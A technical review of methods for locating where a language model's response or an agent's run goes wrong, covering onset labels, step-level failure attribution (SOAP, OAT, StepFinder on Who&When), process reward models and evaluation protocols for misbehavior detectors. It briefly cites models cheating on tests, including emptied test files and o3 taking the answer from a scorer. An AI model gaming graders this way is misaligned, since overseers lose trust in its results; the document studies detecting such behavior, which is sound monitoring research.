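On the 300 responses with marked onsets, its alarms had about the same distribution of positions as the onsets. This is only limited evidence of accuracy, because the distributions can match even when every alarm is in the wrong place. If the harm starts 20 percent of the way through one response and 80 percent through another, a filter that stops the first at 80 percent and the second at 20 percent matches the distribution perfectly but is wrong both times. The Qwen team's comparison is a better test because it checks each response separately.

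### Onset and extent

The Qwen team labels everything after the onset as unsafe. This suits a filter because each label describes the whole text so far, and, as Li and colleagues point out, a response that has become harmful doesn't become safe again when a harmless sentence follows. A filter that stops at the onset also never reaches the later text.

For a reviewer, the same labels mark too many tokens. If the harmful part of a 400-token response runs from token 101 to token 140, the labels mark 300 tokens, including all 40 harmful ones, so recall is 1 and precision is 0.13.

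Using these labels to penalize a model in training could do more harm. If the model cheats and then admits it, the admission comes after the onset, so the penalty also falls on the admission. A developer who wants to discourage only the cheating needs to know where the cheating ends.

This difference also affects the fourth prediction. Copied labels start out as wide as possible, so refinement mostly narrowed these maps rather than widening them, by removing marks from the harmless opening. None of these methods hides the highest-scoring tokens and retrains, as erasing does for images, so the prediction that repeated rounds first help and then overshoot is untested here. Entrenchment follows from the formula for self-training, but no one has measured it. The Qwen team has released its human-marked test set, so a researcher could run a self-trained detector on it after each epoch and count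 how many alarms move toward the marked sentence and how many move away.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it marks | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the label | the whole response | to judge finished responses, or as a first epoch |
| Self-training | from the estimated onset to the end | for a stopping filter, with many harmless responses on the same topics |
| Sampling continuations | the point where the outcome became likely | for a small number of important responses whose outcome a program or model can check |
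| Marks from stronger models | spans, with a beginning and an end | for a reviewer's map, if the misbehavior shows in the text |
| Existing features | tokens where the chosen features are active | for a quick start, or when the definition of misbehavior changes often |

The methods also work in combination. A developer building a stopping filter could self-train on all the data, then sample continuations for a few hundred responses to check whether the learned onsets are plausible. For a reviewer's map, marks from two strong models are probably the best starting point. In either case, people should mark the onset or the span in some responses held out from training.

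## Finding the step where an agent went wrong

The third prediction was that a map would also mark whatever reliably accompanies the misbehavior, as maps of trains also mark the rails. In a failed agent run, an error is most reliably accompanied by its own effects, such as the error messages and failed retries that follow a wrong click. A detector that scores these effects higher than the click places the error too late in the run, a problem Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call downstream contamination.

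The usual goal is to find the decisive step, which is the earliest step that introduced the error that made the run fail. The definition in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) also requires that the agent never repaired the error, and excludes later steps that only carry out, spread or expose the error.

Most of the evidence that detectors point to a step after the mistake comes from individual runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues show four failures in which their uncorrected scores peak after the decisive step. In one, an agent writes faulty code and the score peaks on the crash report. In another, an agent has to compare what three carriers charge to mail a DVD. At step 8 it opens an empty FedEx form instead of looking up DHL as instructed, but the score peaks at step 73, on a page of search results.

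*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines six randomly chosen runs. When the detector missed the marked step, it still flagged steps where an agent described the failure. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also says that models relying only on each step's representation tend to place the error at later steps.

People who write prompts for judges seem to expect judges to make the same mistake. The *TRAJDEBUG* prompt warns against choosing a later step that only repeats or amplifies an error. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), the judge rereads the run several times, and by the third pass it may change its answer only to an earlier step. All of this fits the prediction, but counting the misses before and after the decisive step across a whole benchmark would test it better.

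### How effects differ from background

Retries are harder to deal with than rails because developers can't easily find an equivalent of the photos of empty track. They would need successful runs that contain long chains of failed retries, and these are probably rare because an error that the agent never repairs usually makes the run fail.

Suppose an agent makes the same wrong click in 100 runs and recovers in 40 of them, so 60 percent of runs with this click fail. If runs with five failed retries in a row fail 95 percent of the time, the retries are stronger evidence of failure than the click. A detector that learned these probabilities exactly would score the retries higher, so any threshold low enough to mark the click would also mark the retries. Adding successful runs would help only if they contained similar chains of retries.

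But effects, unlike background, depend on their cause, so a method can trace them back to an earlier step. For example, a crash report often names the line of code that crashed, and an agent's next action responds to the page it just opened.

### Passing blame back

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use a method called SOAP to find the step where an agent went wrong. In the first stage, a language model processes each run, and SOAP averages the model's activations over the tokens of each step to get one vector per step. It then computes the singular directions of the vectors from a reference set of failed runs and ranks the directions by how much of the vectors' total squared length each captures. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the leading directions mainly describe ordinary steps.

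SOAP then uses a band $C$ of consecutive directions from the top 20. A step with vector $v$ gets the score

$$S = \frac{1}{q + \epsilon}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} (v \cdot d_c)^2,$$

where $d_c$ is direction $c$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With two directions, projections of 3 and 1 give $q = 5$ and a score of 0.2, while projections of 1 and 1 give a score of 1. A step scores higher the less it has in common with ordinary steps along these directions.

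The second stage uses attention. Let $w_{i,t}$ be the attention that step $t$ pays to earlier step $i$, as a share of its attention to all earlier steps. Each step's new score adds a weighted average of the later scores:

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}.$$

The strength $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The last step has no later steps, so its score doesn't change.

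Here is an example with three steps and a strength of 0.6:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Share of step 2's attention | 1 | – | – |
| Share of step 3's attention | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Average of later scores | 2.78 | 5 | – |
| New score | 5.67 | 4 | 5 |

For step 1, the average is $(1 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 5)/1.8 = 2.78$, and the new score is $4 + 0.6 \times 2.78 = 5.67$, which changes the selected step from step 3 to step 1.

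Step 2 gets a bigger boost than step 1, even though step 3 attends to it only weakly, because the formula divides by the total attention a step receives. SOAP can limit this by passing each step's score only to the few earlier steps it attends to most. If SOAP keeps just one earlier step for each, step 3's score goes only to step 1, whose score rises to $4 + 0.6 \times (1 + 5)/2 = 5.8$, while step 2's score stays at 1.

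In the run that crashed, the faulty code originally scored 17.4 and the crash report scored 21.6 (both in thousandths). Passing the report's score back to the code raised the code's score by $0.6 \times 21.6 \approx 13.0$, to 30.4.

### Where passing blame back helps

In Who&When, the best-known benchmark for this task, Zhang, Yin and colleagues had experts mark the step responsible for the failure in each of 184 failed runs. Its generated split has 126 runs of at most ten steps, from automatically assembled teams of agents. The hand-crafted split has 58 runs from a manually designed team, averaging 52 steps. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also used two newer benchmarks, CORRECT-Error and TraceElephant. The table shows how often the highest-scoring step was the marked one.

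| Accuracy, percent | Before passing back | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated | 39.15 | 47.62 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 33.33 | 34.48 |
| CORRECT-Error | 61.38 | 61.78 |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent runs | 33.33 | 35.66 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One runs | 21.01 | 23.19 |

SOAP's gain is large only on the generated subset, where it got 16 more predictions right out of 189 (63 test runs in each of three random splits). On the hand-crafted subset, it got one more right out of 87. The pattern was similar with a second language model.

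Attention seems to matter on the generated split. Averaging all later scores equally gave 40.21 percent accuracy, and penalizing late steps gave 40.74 percent. The gain also depends on passing each score to a single earlier step. When SOAP spread each score over all the earlier steps the model had read, accuracy was again 40.21 percent.

The hand-crafted runs benefit surprisingly little, given that effects have more time to accumulate in long runs. One possible reason is that the language model processes at most 8,192 tokens at a time. The oldest steps are dropped first, and blame can't pass from a step to one that is no longer in the input. The misses may also have causes other than contamination.

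SOAP needs no step labels for its reference set, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used step labels on 20 percent of the runs to tune the band, the layers and the strength. With the same kind of tuning, random directions reached 33.33 percent on the generated split, compared with 12.10 percent for random guessing. The directions from failed runs therefore account for about 14 of the 36 percentage points that SOAP gains over guessing.

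The coarse label seems to add little here. When the reference set was a synthetic mix of successful and failed runs, accuracy was 46.56 percent. SOAP seems to work mainly by finding unusual steps, without learning what separates failed runs from successful ones.

One experiment tests nearly the same thing as adding photos of empty track. If the reference set contains retries and error messages, SOAP should treat them as more ordinary and score them lower. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues removed them from the reference set by building it only from steps before the decisive one. On the generated split, this gave 36.51 percent, compared with 39.68 percent for the same number of steps chosen at random. The co-occurrence explanation predicts this drop. But the result reversed with the second language model (44.97 against 39.15), so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

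### How far back to go

Tracing blame to earlier steps can also go too far. *DeFA* (2026) describes a failed run in which an error spreads from step 12 to step 16 and then to step 19, and the annotators marked step 16 rather than step 12. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes the source of an error chain from the decisive error.

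*AgentEval* (2026) compares three strategies that differ in how far back they search for the cause of a failure. Searching further back raised the rate of false attributions from 6 to 14 percent, because some early errors were temporary or the agent had already made up for them. Stopping too soon also causes errors. In a third of the wrong attributions the paper analyzes, the true cause was at least three steps before the one identified.

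*SIRCA* (2026) points out that a step's effect on the outcome often doesn't show whether the error began there or carried over from an earlier step. If an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and ignores a "back" button at step 16, correcting either step might save the run, so testing whether a correction would have saved the run may not show where the error began.

Some judges therefore examine the inputs and options available at each step. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), a step is the origin if it received valid inputs and still produced a wrong output. If its inputs were already wrong, the search continues upstream. The judge in DeFA also considers whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. This is probably more useful to a developer than always choosing the earliest error, because it identifies a decision the agent could have made differently.

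### Successful runs, synthetic errors and prompted judges

Yeh and colleagues train a detector called OAT only on successful runs, and about 80 were enough. It learns how a language model's activations change during these runs, then reconstructs each step of a failed run and scores the step by its reconstruction error.

OAT can also set its threshold without step labels. Yeh and colleagues choose the score that 20 percent of steps exceed in successful runs held out from training. If ordinary steps in failed runs score similarly, about 20 of every 100 will be falsely marked. On 88 failed runs from the same benchmark as the training runs, 44 percent of the marked steps were bad, and the marks covered 48 percent of all bad steps.

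For these figures, Yeh and colleagues count every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure, not just the decisive step, because several errors often combine. Under this definition, it can be correct to mark a later error that follows from an earlier one.

StepFinder learns from synthetic step labels. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write new versions of failed runs, each with a new error at a known step, which gave them 4,168 training runs. Their detector applies a small penalty to late steps to counter its tendency to choose them. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy by less than three points on each split of Who&When.

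Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared these detectors with SOAP and with prompted judges. ErrorProbe and CHIEF are judges that work in several stages. Of the two, only CHIEF checks each step's inputs.

| Accuracy on Who&When, percent | Generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 47.6 | 34.5 |
| OAT | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| StepFinder | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5, reading the run once | 18.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 with ErrorProbe | 49.2 | 16.1 |
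| GPT-5 with CHIEF | 27.5 | 25.3 |
| Choosing the longest step | 19.1 | 19.5 |

The table probably understates the other detectors. SOAP had labeled runs from the same benchmark for tuning, while OAT learned from a different benchmark and StepFinder had to use a different text encoder. Zhu and colleagues report 29.6 and 23.0 percent for StepFinder in their own tests. Still, choosing the longest step beat both detectors here, which suggests neither transfers well to new conditions. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer judges may do better.

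Judges are much better at naming the responsible agent than the responsible step. On the hand-crafted split, GPT-4o named the right agent in 60 percent of runs and the right step in 7 percent. A short list of likely steps may be more useful to a reviewer than a single answer. SOAP's five highest-scoring steps included the decisive one in 51 percent of the hand-crafted runs.

A method can find most synthetic errors but miss most natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to rank the decisive step above the other steps of the same run. It found 90.9 percent of injected errors but only 27.1 percent of errors in natural failures from TraceElephant. They trained it separately on each benchmark's labels, so transfer alone doesn't explain the gap. The natural set had 218 runs to learn from, compared with 6,257 in the synthetic set, and its runs were about four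 times as long.

### Multiple-instance learning on action logs

The best direct evidence that labels on whole sequences can locate bad actions comes from computer security, in research on insider threats, people who misuse their legitimate access to an organization's systems. In *RMSL*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on logged sequences of users' actions, labeled only by whether they contained malicious behavior.

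Training has three stages. The detector first learns several clusters of normal behavior from harmless sequences and scores actions by their distance from the nearest cluster. It then trains on the coarse labels with a top-$k$ mean. Finally, it trains on its own marks, giving more weight to high-confidence ones.

The table shows AUROC for individual actions on two versions of a standard dataset.

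| | Version 4.2 | Version 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores from a sequence classifier | 0.741 | 0.814 |
| Best detector without labels for malicious behavior | 0.884 | 0.920 |
| RMSL | 0.970 | 0.957 |

Coarse labels helped, but only with a suitable method. The sequence classifier also learned from coarse labels, but its attention scores were worse at locating malicious actions than detectors that used no such labels.

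The order of the stages matters too. Starting from normal behavior makes the detector less likely to train on whichever actions score highest at first, and the first two stages together did better than the second alone. Self-training improved the results slightly more, so it corrected more errors than it entrenched, if it entrenched any.

RMSL's task is easier than finding the decisive step, because marking any malicious action counts as correct. If a user copies secret files and then emails them out, marking only the email is still partly right. But a reviewer would see many false alarms. On version 4.2, RMSL found 91 percent of malicious actions and flagged 9 percent of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is malicious, 10,000 actions would produce about nine correct marks and about 900 false ones.

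*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) found that averaging an agent's steps before scoring them hides the bad step, much as mean pooling does with tokens. Three standard anomaly detectors that used such averages reached an F1 of 0.53 to 0.69 on whole runs, while flagging every run would have scored about 0.63. A network that processed the steps in order reached 0.92.

That network also learned to check whether a plan suits its task, so the average may not explain the whole difference. These are also detection results, so they don't show whether the network could find the bad step. Averaging within a step seems safer. SOAP's uncorrected accuracy on the generated split was 39.15 percent when it averaged a step's tokens and 29.10 percent when it used only the last token.

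### Training step scores on outcomes

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers usually use these scores to train another model or choose among its answers. Several groups have tried to train process reward models using only the final outcome.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats finding the faulty step as multiple-instance learning, where each instance is a prefix of the solution ending at a certain step. A prefix is bad if it contains an error, so every prefix after the first bad one is also bad. The last prefix therefore always has the same label as the whole solution. A detector with attention pooling could classify every solution correctly by attending only to the last prefix, without learning where the error began.

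*FreePRM* (2025) labels every step with the run's outcome but lets the model assign some probability to "unsure". The model doesn't have this option for the last step, because that step is most closely related to the outcome. This makes sense for predicting outcomes, but it could also teach the model to place errors at the end of a run.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) presents TIPS, a method in which a language model writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then judges the outcome. TIPS rewards the model only when its verdict on the outcome is correct. Reasoning that finds real errors should lead to correct verdicts more often, so training should also improve the step labels.

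ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a math solution. Training one small Qwen model on 3,200 outcome labels raised its F1 on this test from 60.3 to 85.2. A related model's F1 rose from 63.8 to 77.7. Two older methods of learning from outcomes gave that related model an F1 of only 26.7 to 45.3, even with up to 197,000 labels.

The gain was much smaller for agents. On AgentProcessBench, a similar test for agent traces, the first model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7 to 49.1 percent. Fan and colleagues tested the same model before and after training, so these comparisons show that the coarse labels added about 25 points in math and 5 in agent traces to what the pretrained model could already do.

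Their theory suggests a reason for the difference. Let $Z$ be the model's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ the model's internal representation before it starts reasoning. If the verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning gives about the steps. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, and the second is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the model were given the correctness of each step.

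Suppose the first term is 0.9 bits and the verdict is wrong 5 percent of the time, which makes the second term 0.29 bits. In math, correct steps nearly always lead to a correct answer, so the third term might be 0.1 bits, and the reasoning must then contain at least 0.51 bits of information about the steps. An agent can recover from a wrong step, or take correct steps and fail because a website is down. If this raises the third term to 0.6 bits, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.01 bits. The reasoning may still contain more than that, but the outcome labels no longer require it. The minimum also falls if the model can guess the outcome from a shortcut without checking the steps, because this shrinks the first term.

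Another approach uses the outcome training that a model has already had. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model after reinforcement learning with an earlier version of itself. They score each token by

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the trained and the earlier model give to token $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. If training lowered the probability of a token from 0.08 to 0.02, the score is $\beta \ln 0.25 \approx -1.4\beta$. They combine the token scores into one score per step and predict that the lowest-scoring step is the decisive one. On the hand-crafted split of Who&When, this came close to AgenTracer, a judge trained specifically for the task.

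In theory, such a score should resist downstream contamination. If the trained model is optimal, the score measures how much better an action is than the model's average action in the same situation. A sensible retry after a wrong click can then score well even though the run is going badly. Real models are only approximately optimal, and Oh and colleagues found that the best way to combine the scores varies by task, so this advantage may not hold in practice. One could test this by applying the method and SOAP's uncorrected scores to the same failed runs and comparing how many of their misses come after the decisive step.

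## Testing whether a map is right

The fifth prediction was that developers can't soundly choose thresholds or methods without some fine labels. Researchers have tested this in object localization, the task of drawing a box or mask around the one labeled object in an image. When they gave every method the same fine labels, several years of reported progress disappeared.

### Equal fine labels for every method

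Between 2016 and 2019, a series of papers reported large gains over class activation maps. On CUB, a standard set of bird photos, the share of images for which a model predicted both the right class and a good bounding box rose from 49.4 to 62.3 percent. But the papers chose their settings in different ways, and some used the test set to do it.

Choe and colleagues split each of three datasets into a training set with only class labels, a small tuning set with boxes or masks (about 5 to 25 images per class), and a test set for the final score. For each method, they tried 30 random settings on each dataset with each of three networks and kept the setting that did best on the tuning images.

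| Method | Average localization score |
|---|---|
| Centered blob | 50.5 |
| Class activation map | 64.5 |
| Five later methods | 60.8 to 64.0 |
| Network trained directly on the tuning images | 72.3 |

No later method beat the class activation map on average. However, in the first version of the study, which used somewhat different measures, the best later method beat it by 0.2 points.

Part of the earlier progress came from fixed thresholds. Many papers marked everything above 20 percent of the map's maximum as part of the object. Methods that erase the best evidence produce flatter maps, so more of the object passes that threshold. But lowering the threshold on the ordinary map has much the same effect.

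The usual localization measure required both the right class and a good box, so methods that classified better appeared to localize better. Two of the later methods raised classification accuracy by 2.8 and 2.3 points on average while their localization got worse. A benchmark for text detectors could have the same flaw if it credited a correct location only when the detector's verdict on the whole response was also correct.

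These results cover methods published up to 2020, before the systems built on pretrained segmenters.

### The centered blob and the few labeled images

The centered blob is a map that is brightest in the middle of the image and fades toward the edges. It does not depend on the image, so it serves as a content-blind baseline. On CUB, Choe and colleagues found that 66 percent of randomly chosen settings did worse than the blob, so a developer who had to guess the settings would usually have done better with the blob.

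They suspect that CUB is hard because every photo contains a bird, and the classifier can identify a species from a few of the bird's parts. Adding photos without birds might help, like the photos of empty tracks in the train example.

The network in the last row of the table used the tuning images for training instead of for choosing settings. In the longer version of the study, it needed one labeled image per class to beat the class activation map on CUB and on OpenImages, a set of varied photos, and three per class on ImageNet. CUB has 200 bird species, so one image per class still gives the network 200 birds to learn from, which makes that result less surprising.

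A developer who has some labeled spans should therefore try training on them before using them only to set a threshold. This will probably work best for misbehavior that looks similar from case to case, such as emptied test files. Alfano and colleagues' probe located harmful text much better with a label for every chunk, which suggests that fine labels are just as valuable in agent traces.

In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) argue that the new benchmark still gave methods too much help. It used the boxes in the test set to choose each method's threshold, and its tuning set for ImageNet required boxes on 10,000 images. They also found that some later papers still tuned on the test set.

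They then tuned without the human-drawn boxes, choosing models by classification accuracy and setting thresholds with an automatic rule, and localization dropped sharply. One reason is that localization often peaks early in training and then declines while classification is still improving, so the version that classifies best may have a poor map.

Rough boxes from existing models worked much better. Methods tuned on these came close to methods tuned on human boxes. For images, then, the fifth prediction holds, except that the fine labels used for tuning don't have to be very accurate. For agent traces, marks from a strong language model might be good enough to choose a threshold, which would save the human labels for the final test. (One of the three box generators had itself learned from boxes on other images, so this doesn't always avoid fine labels.)

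### Always naming the last step

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, by Naagarajan and Streif, reports a result for agent traces that is similar to the centered blob. The agents handle airline bookings or retail orders for a simulated customer, and the final state of a database determines whether they succeeded. In the three groups of failed runs by Llama agents, always blaming the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time. GPT-4o read the runs and did worse in all three groups.

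The rule does so well because of how the labels were made. For each failed run, Naagarajan and Streif replay the agent's actions and check after every step whether the correct actions could still produce the required database. The decisive step is the first one after which the correct actions no longer can. For example, if the agent cancels a booking that it cannot restore, the cancellation is the decisive step.

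Most failures have no such step. The agent leaves the work undone, and someone could still complete the task after its last action. The convention is to label these omissions at the point where the agent gave up, for example by handing the customer over to a person. That point is at or near the end of the run.

In a set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in 66, or 11 percent. On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best rule for picking the step by its position was right 44.2 percent of the time, compared with 42.5 percent for random guessing. Random guessing does this well because many of the runs have very few steps. The confirmed steps came 42 percent of the way through the run on average, so always picking the last step gains little.

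The share of failures with a confirmed step varies widely. With the same agent, it was 36 percent for airline tasks and 2 percent for retail tasks. It was 87 percent for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks from a newer benchmark. For a coding agent, the share depended on how a lost task was defined in replay. It was 7.6 percent if a task was lost when the program failed after the reference repair, and 52.4 percent if a task was lost when the repair no longer applied as a patch. A benchmark that requires one decisive step per run cannot show these differences.

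### Gain over the best position rule

To correct for position, Naagarajan and Streif report a method's gain,

$$L = A - A_{\text{pos}},$$

where $A$ is the method's accuracy and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy of the best rule among "first step", "middle step" and "last step". They choose the best rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, many times over, so that the rule gets no credit for a lucky choice. A method that gets 70 percent right where the last step is right 67 percent of the time has a gain of only 3 points.

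They applied this to ten published results on Who&When. An advantage counts as clear if the 95 percent interval for the gain excludes zero.

| Split and system | Accuracy, percent | Gain, points | Clear advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated: RAFFLES | 51.6 | 35.7 | yes |
| Generated: AgenTracer, given the task's answer | 42.9 | 27.0 | yes |
| Generated: CORRECT | 38.1 | 22.2 | yes |
| Generated: AgenTracer, without the answer | 37.3 | 21.4 | yes |
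| Generated: best in the original paper | 25.4 | 9.5 | no |
| Hand-crafted: CHIEF | 29.3 | 17.2 | yes |
| Hand-crafted: RAFFLES | 27.6 | 15.5 | yes |
| Hand-crafted: AgenTracer | 20.7 | 8.6 | no |
| Hand-crafted: CORRECT | 17.2 | 5.1 | no |
| Hand-crafted: best in the original paper | 8.6 | −3.4 | no |

Six of the ten results keep a clear advantage, so some systems do get useful information from the run. But the advantage may not hold under other conditions. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran CORRECT with GPT-4o on half of the generated runs, it got 15.3 percent right, about the same as always naming the first step.

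Three position rules are also weak baselines. On the generated split, always naming the second step is right 26.0 percent of the time. That is higher than the best result in the original paper and the 18.5 percent that GPT-5 got from a single reading in the previous section's comparison, though that comparison used only half of the runs. SOAP does much better than this rule, at 47.6 percent.

### Too late on one benchmark, too early on another

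The previous section described detectors that point too late because the effects of an error look worse than the error. In the airline runs, GPT-4o tended to point too early. Among 32 failed runs with at least six steps, it chose one of the first two steps 18 times and the labeled step only 6 times.

Both can be true because the two sets of labels mark different events. The Who&When labels mark the step that introduced an error, which usually has many steps after it. Most of the airline labels mark the point where the agent gave up, which has few or no steps after it. GPT-4o was looking for an early cause, so its answers came before those labels.

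An experiment with another judge, a Mistral model, supports this. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 percent on one group of airline runs and from 5 to 31 percent on another. The model still did worse than a rule that always names the last step.

Labels near the end of a run can also hide the error that work on segmentation leads us to expect. A detector that always marks the last failed retry would do badly on Who&When, but it could do very well on runs whose label is the last step. Test results should therefore include where the labels fall and how far the detector's marks are from them.

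### Fine labels that go uncounted

Fine labels can influence a detector that never trains on them. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues list SOAP among the methods that use no step labels, but they disclose that they tuned its layers and other settings on labeled steps.

The tuning used about 25 labeled runs for the generated part of Who&When and about 445 for the largest benchmark. Who&When's experts needed 27 minutes per run, so labeling 25 runs would take about 11 hours. This is a modest amount of work, but a developer who reads "no step labels" would not plan for it.

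Choosing among many settings on so few runs also inflates the tuning score. Suppose a developer tries 30 settings on 25 labeled runs, and every setting has a true accuracy of 40 percent. The standard error of each measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/25} \approx 0.10$. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 30 measured accuracies will be about two standard errors too high, or about 60 percent. Correcting this requires runs that were not used to choose the setting.

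Rewriting a judge's prompt after seeing which steps it missed also tunes the judge on fine labels. For a fair comparison, the developer should count every labeled run that influenced a choice and give the same number of runs to competing methods, including the position rules and a small detector trained directly on the labels.

### Disagreement about the right answer

Even careful annotators disagree about where an error begins and ends. In an example from *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), a source says that a mushroom grows in China, and a model writes "cultivated in northern China". Only "northern" lacks support. If an annotator marks the whole four-word phrase, a map that marks only "northern" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. The map is right, but the label is too wide, so the low recall looks like under-localization.

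Two people who marked 100 long answers for the *ENOKI* dataset agreed on about 80 percent of characters. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58. Rykov and colleagues compared automatic labels with the labels the annotators settled on. F1 was 0.87 for whole sentences and 0.57 for spans, so the automatic labels look good or mediocre depending on the unit scored.

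*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule to decide where each marked error starts and ends. Annotators correct the mistakes in an image caption while otherwise keeping its wording and structure, and the words that differ between the two versions become the label. In the mushroom example, deleting "northern" makes the sentence correct, so only that word is labeled.

The rule works less well for cheating. In the run where o3 took the answer from the scorer, the smallest correction that disables the cheat is to change the line that returned the answer. Marking only that line would leave out the search for the answer, which a reviewer would also want to see. For code, annotators probably need one label for the smallest part whose removal stops the misbehavior and another for everything that belongs to the misbehavior.

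Planting errors at known places avoids disputes about where the errors are, but it makes the test too easy. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 66 percent of the wrong tokens in captions with planted errors and 12 percent in captions with natural ones. A misbehavior detector should therefore be tested on misbehavior that models produced on their own.

Steps have clearer edges than phrases, but people and models still disagree about which step is responsible. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, compared a judge with human labels on 150 runs. In 80 percent of runs, the judge's step was within one step of the human's. When they labeled every point as before or after the error, agreement was 90 percent. That measure is more forgiving because, in a run of 20 steps, choosing step 12 instead of step 10 changes only two of the 20 labels.

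Several steps may also share responsibility. Naagarajan and Streif examined a set of 143 traces and found more than one marked error in 81 percent of them. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) have annotators name one primary cause and, where needed, an ordered chain of other contributing steps. With these labels, a detector that marks a later step in the chain gets a different score from one that marks an unrelated step.

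### A test protocol

1. **Define the location.** Decide whether annotators should mark the point where misbehavior became likely, where it began or where it became visible. Let them answer "no location" for omissions and other failures that no particular step explains.

2. **Label a small random sample.** Use natural misbehavior and add honest runs of the same tasks. Have two people label each run separately and keep both versions, since a detector can't be expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other.

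3. **Split the sample by task into a tuning part and a test part.** Make every choice on the tuning part, including the threshold, the layer and the prompt. Use the test part once.

4. **Prepare the baselines.** Find the best content-blind rule on the tuning part, and let it mark about as many steps as the detector does. Train a small detector on the tuning labels as well.

5. **Report the errors separately.** Give precision, recall, the ratio of marked to true length, and the signed distance from the first bad step to the first mark. Report the "no location" runs on their own.

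The length ratio equals recall divided by precision whenever the marks and the bad steps overlap. The ratio is most informative when they don't overlap, because precision and recall are then both zero regardless of how much the map marked.

Here is an invented test part with seven runs of 12 steps each. The tuning runs have already fixed the detector's threshold.

| Run | Bad steps | Marked steps | Precision | Recall | Length ratio | Signed distance |
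|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4–5 | 4–7 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9–10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| C | 3–6 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 10–12 | 10–12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 6 | 8–9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| F | no location | 12 | – | – | – | – |
| G | none (honest run) | none | – | – | – | – |

In runs A to E, the detector marks 12 steps, and 6 of them are among the 11 bad ones. Precision is therefore 6/12 = 0.50, recall is 6/11 = 0.55, and the length ratio is 12/11 = 1.09. Only run D's map is about the right size. The ratio is still close to 1 because the map is too wide in A and too narrow in C, and these errors nearly cancel in the total. A lower threshold might help with C but would probably make A worse.

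The mark comes one step late in B and two steps late in E, and no mark in the five runs comes early. To check whether the detector is responding to the effects of the error, the developer should edit the bad step and see whether the later score falls. If annotators often differ by one step, B may be a near miss, so the developer should report results with and without a one-step tolerance.

Run F failed because the agent stopped with the work half done. The detector correctly classified the run as bad but incorrectly marked step 12. If the convention had been to label the last step, this mark would have counted as a success.

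Suppose the best content-blind rule on the tuning runs was to mark steps 4 to 6. In runs A to E, it marks 15 steps and, like the detector, finds 6 of the 11 bad ones. Its precision is 0.40 and its recall is 0.55, so reading the runs improves the detector's precision by 0.10 but doesn't improve its recall. In the honest run, the rule marks three harmless steps, while the detector marks none.

Five runs are far too few to tell a score of 0.50 from one of 0.40. If a detector names the right step in half of 100 test runs, the 95 percent interval is about 10 percentage points on either side. Labeling those 100 runs would take each annotator about 46 hours at Who&When's pace. The developer should compute the intervals by resampling whole runs, because steps in the same run tend to be right or wrong together.
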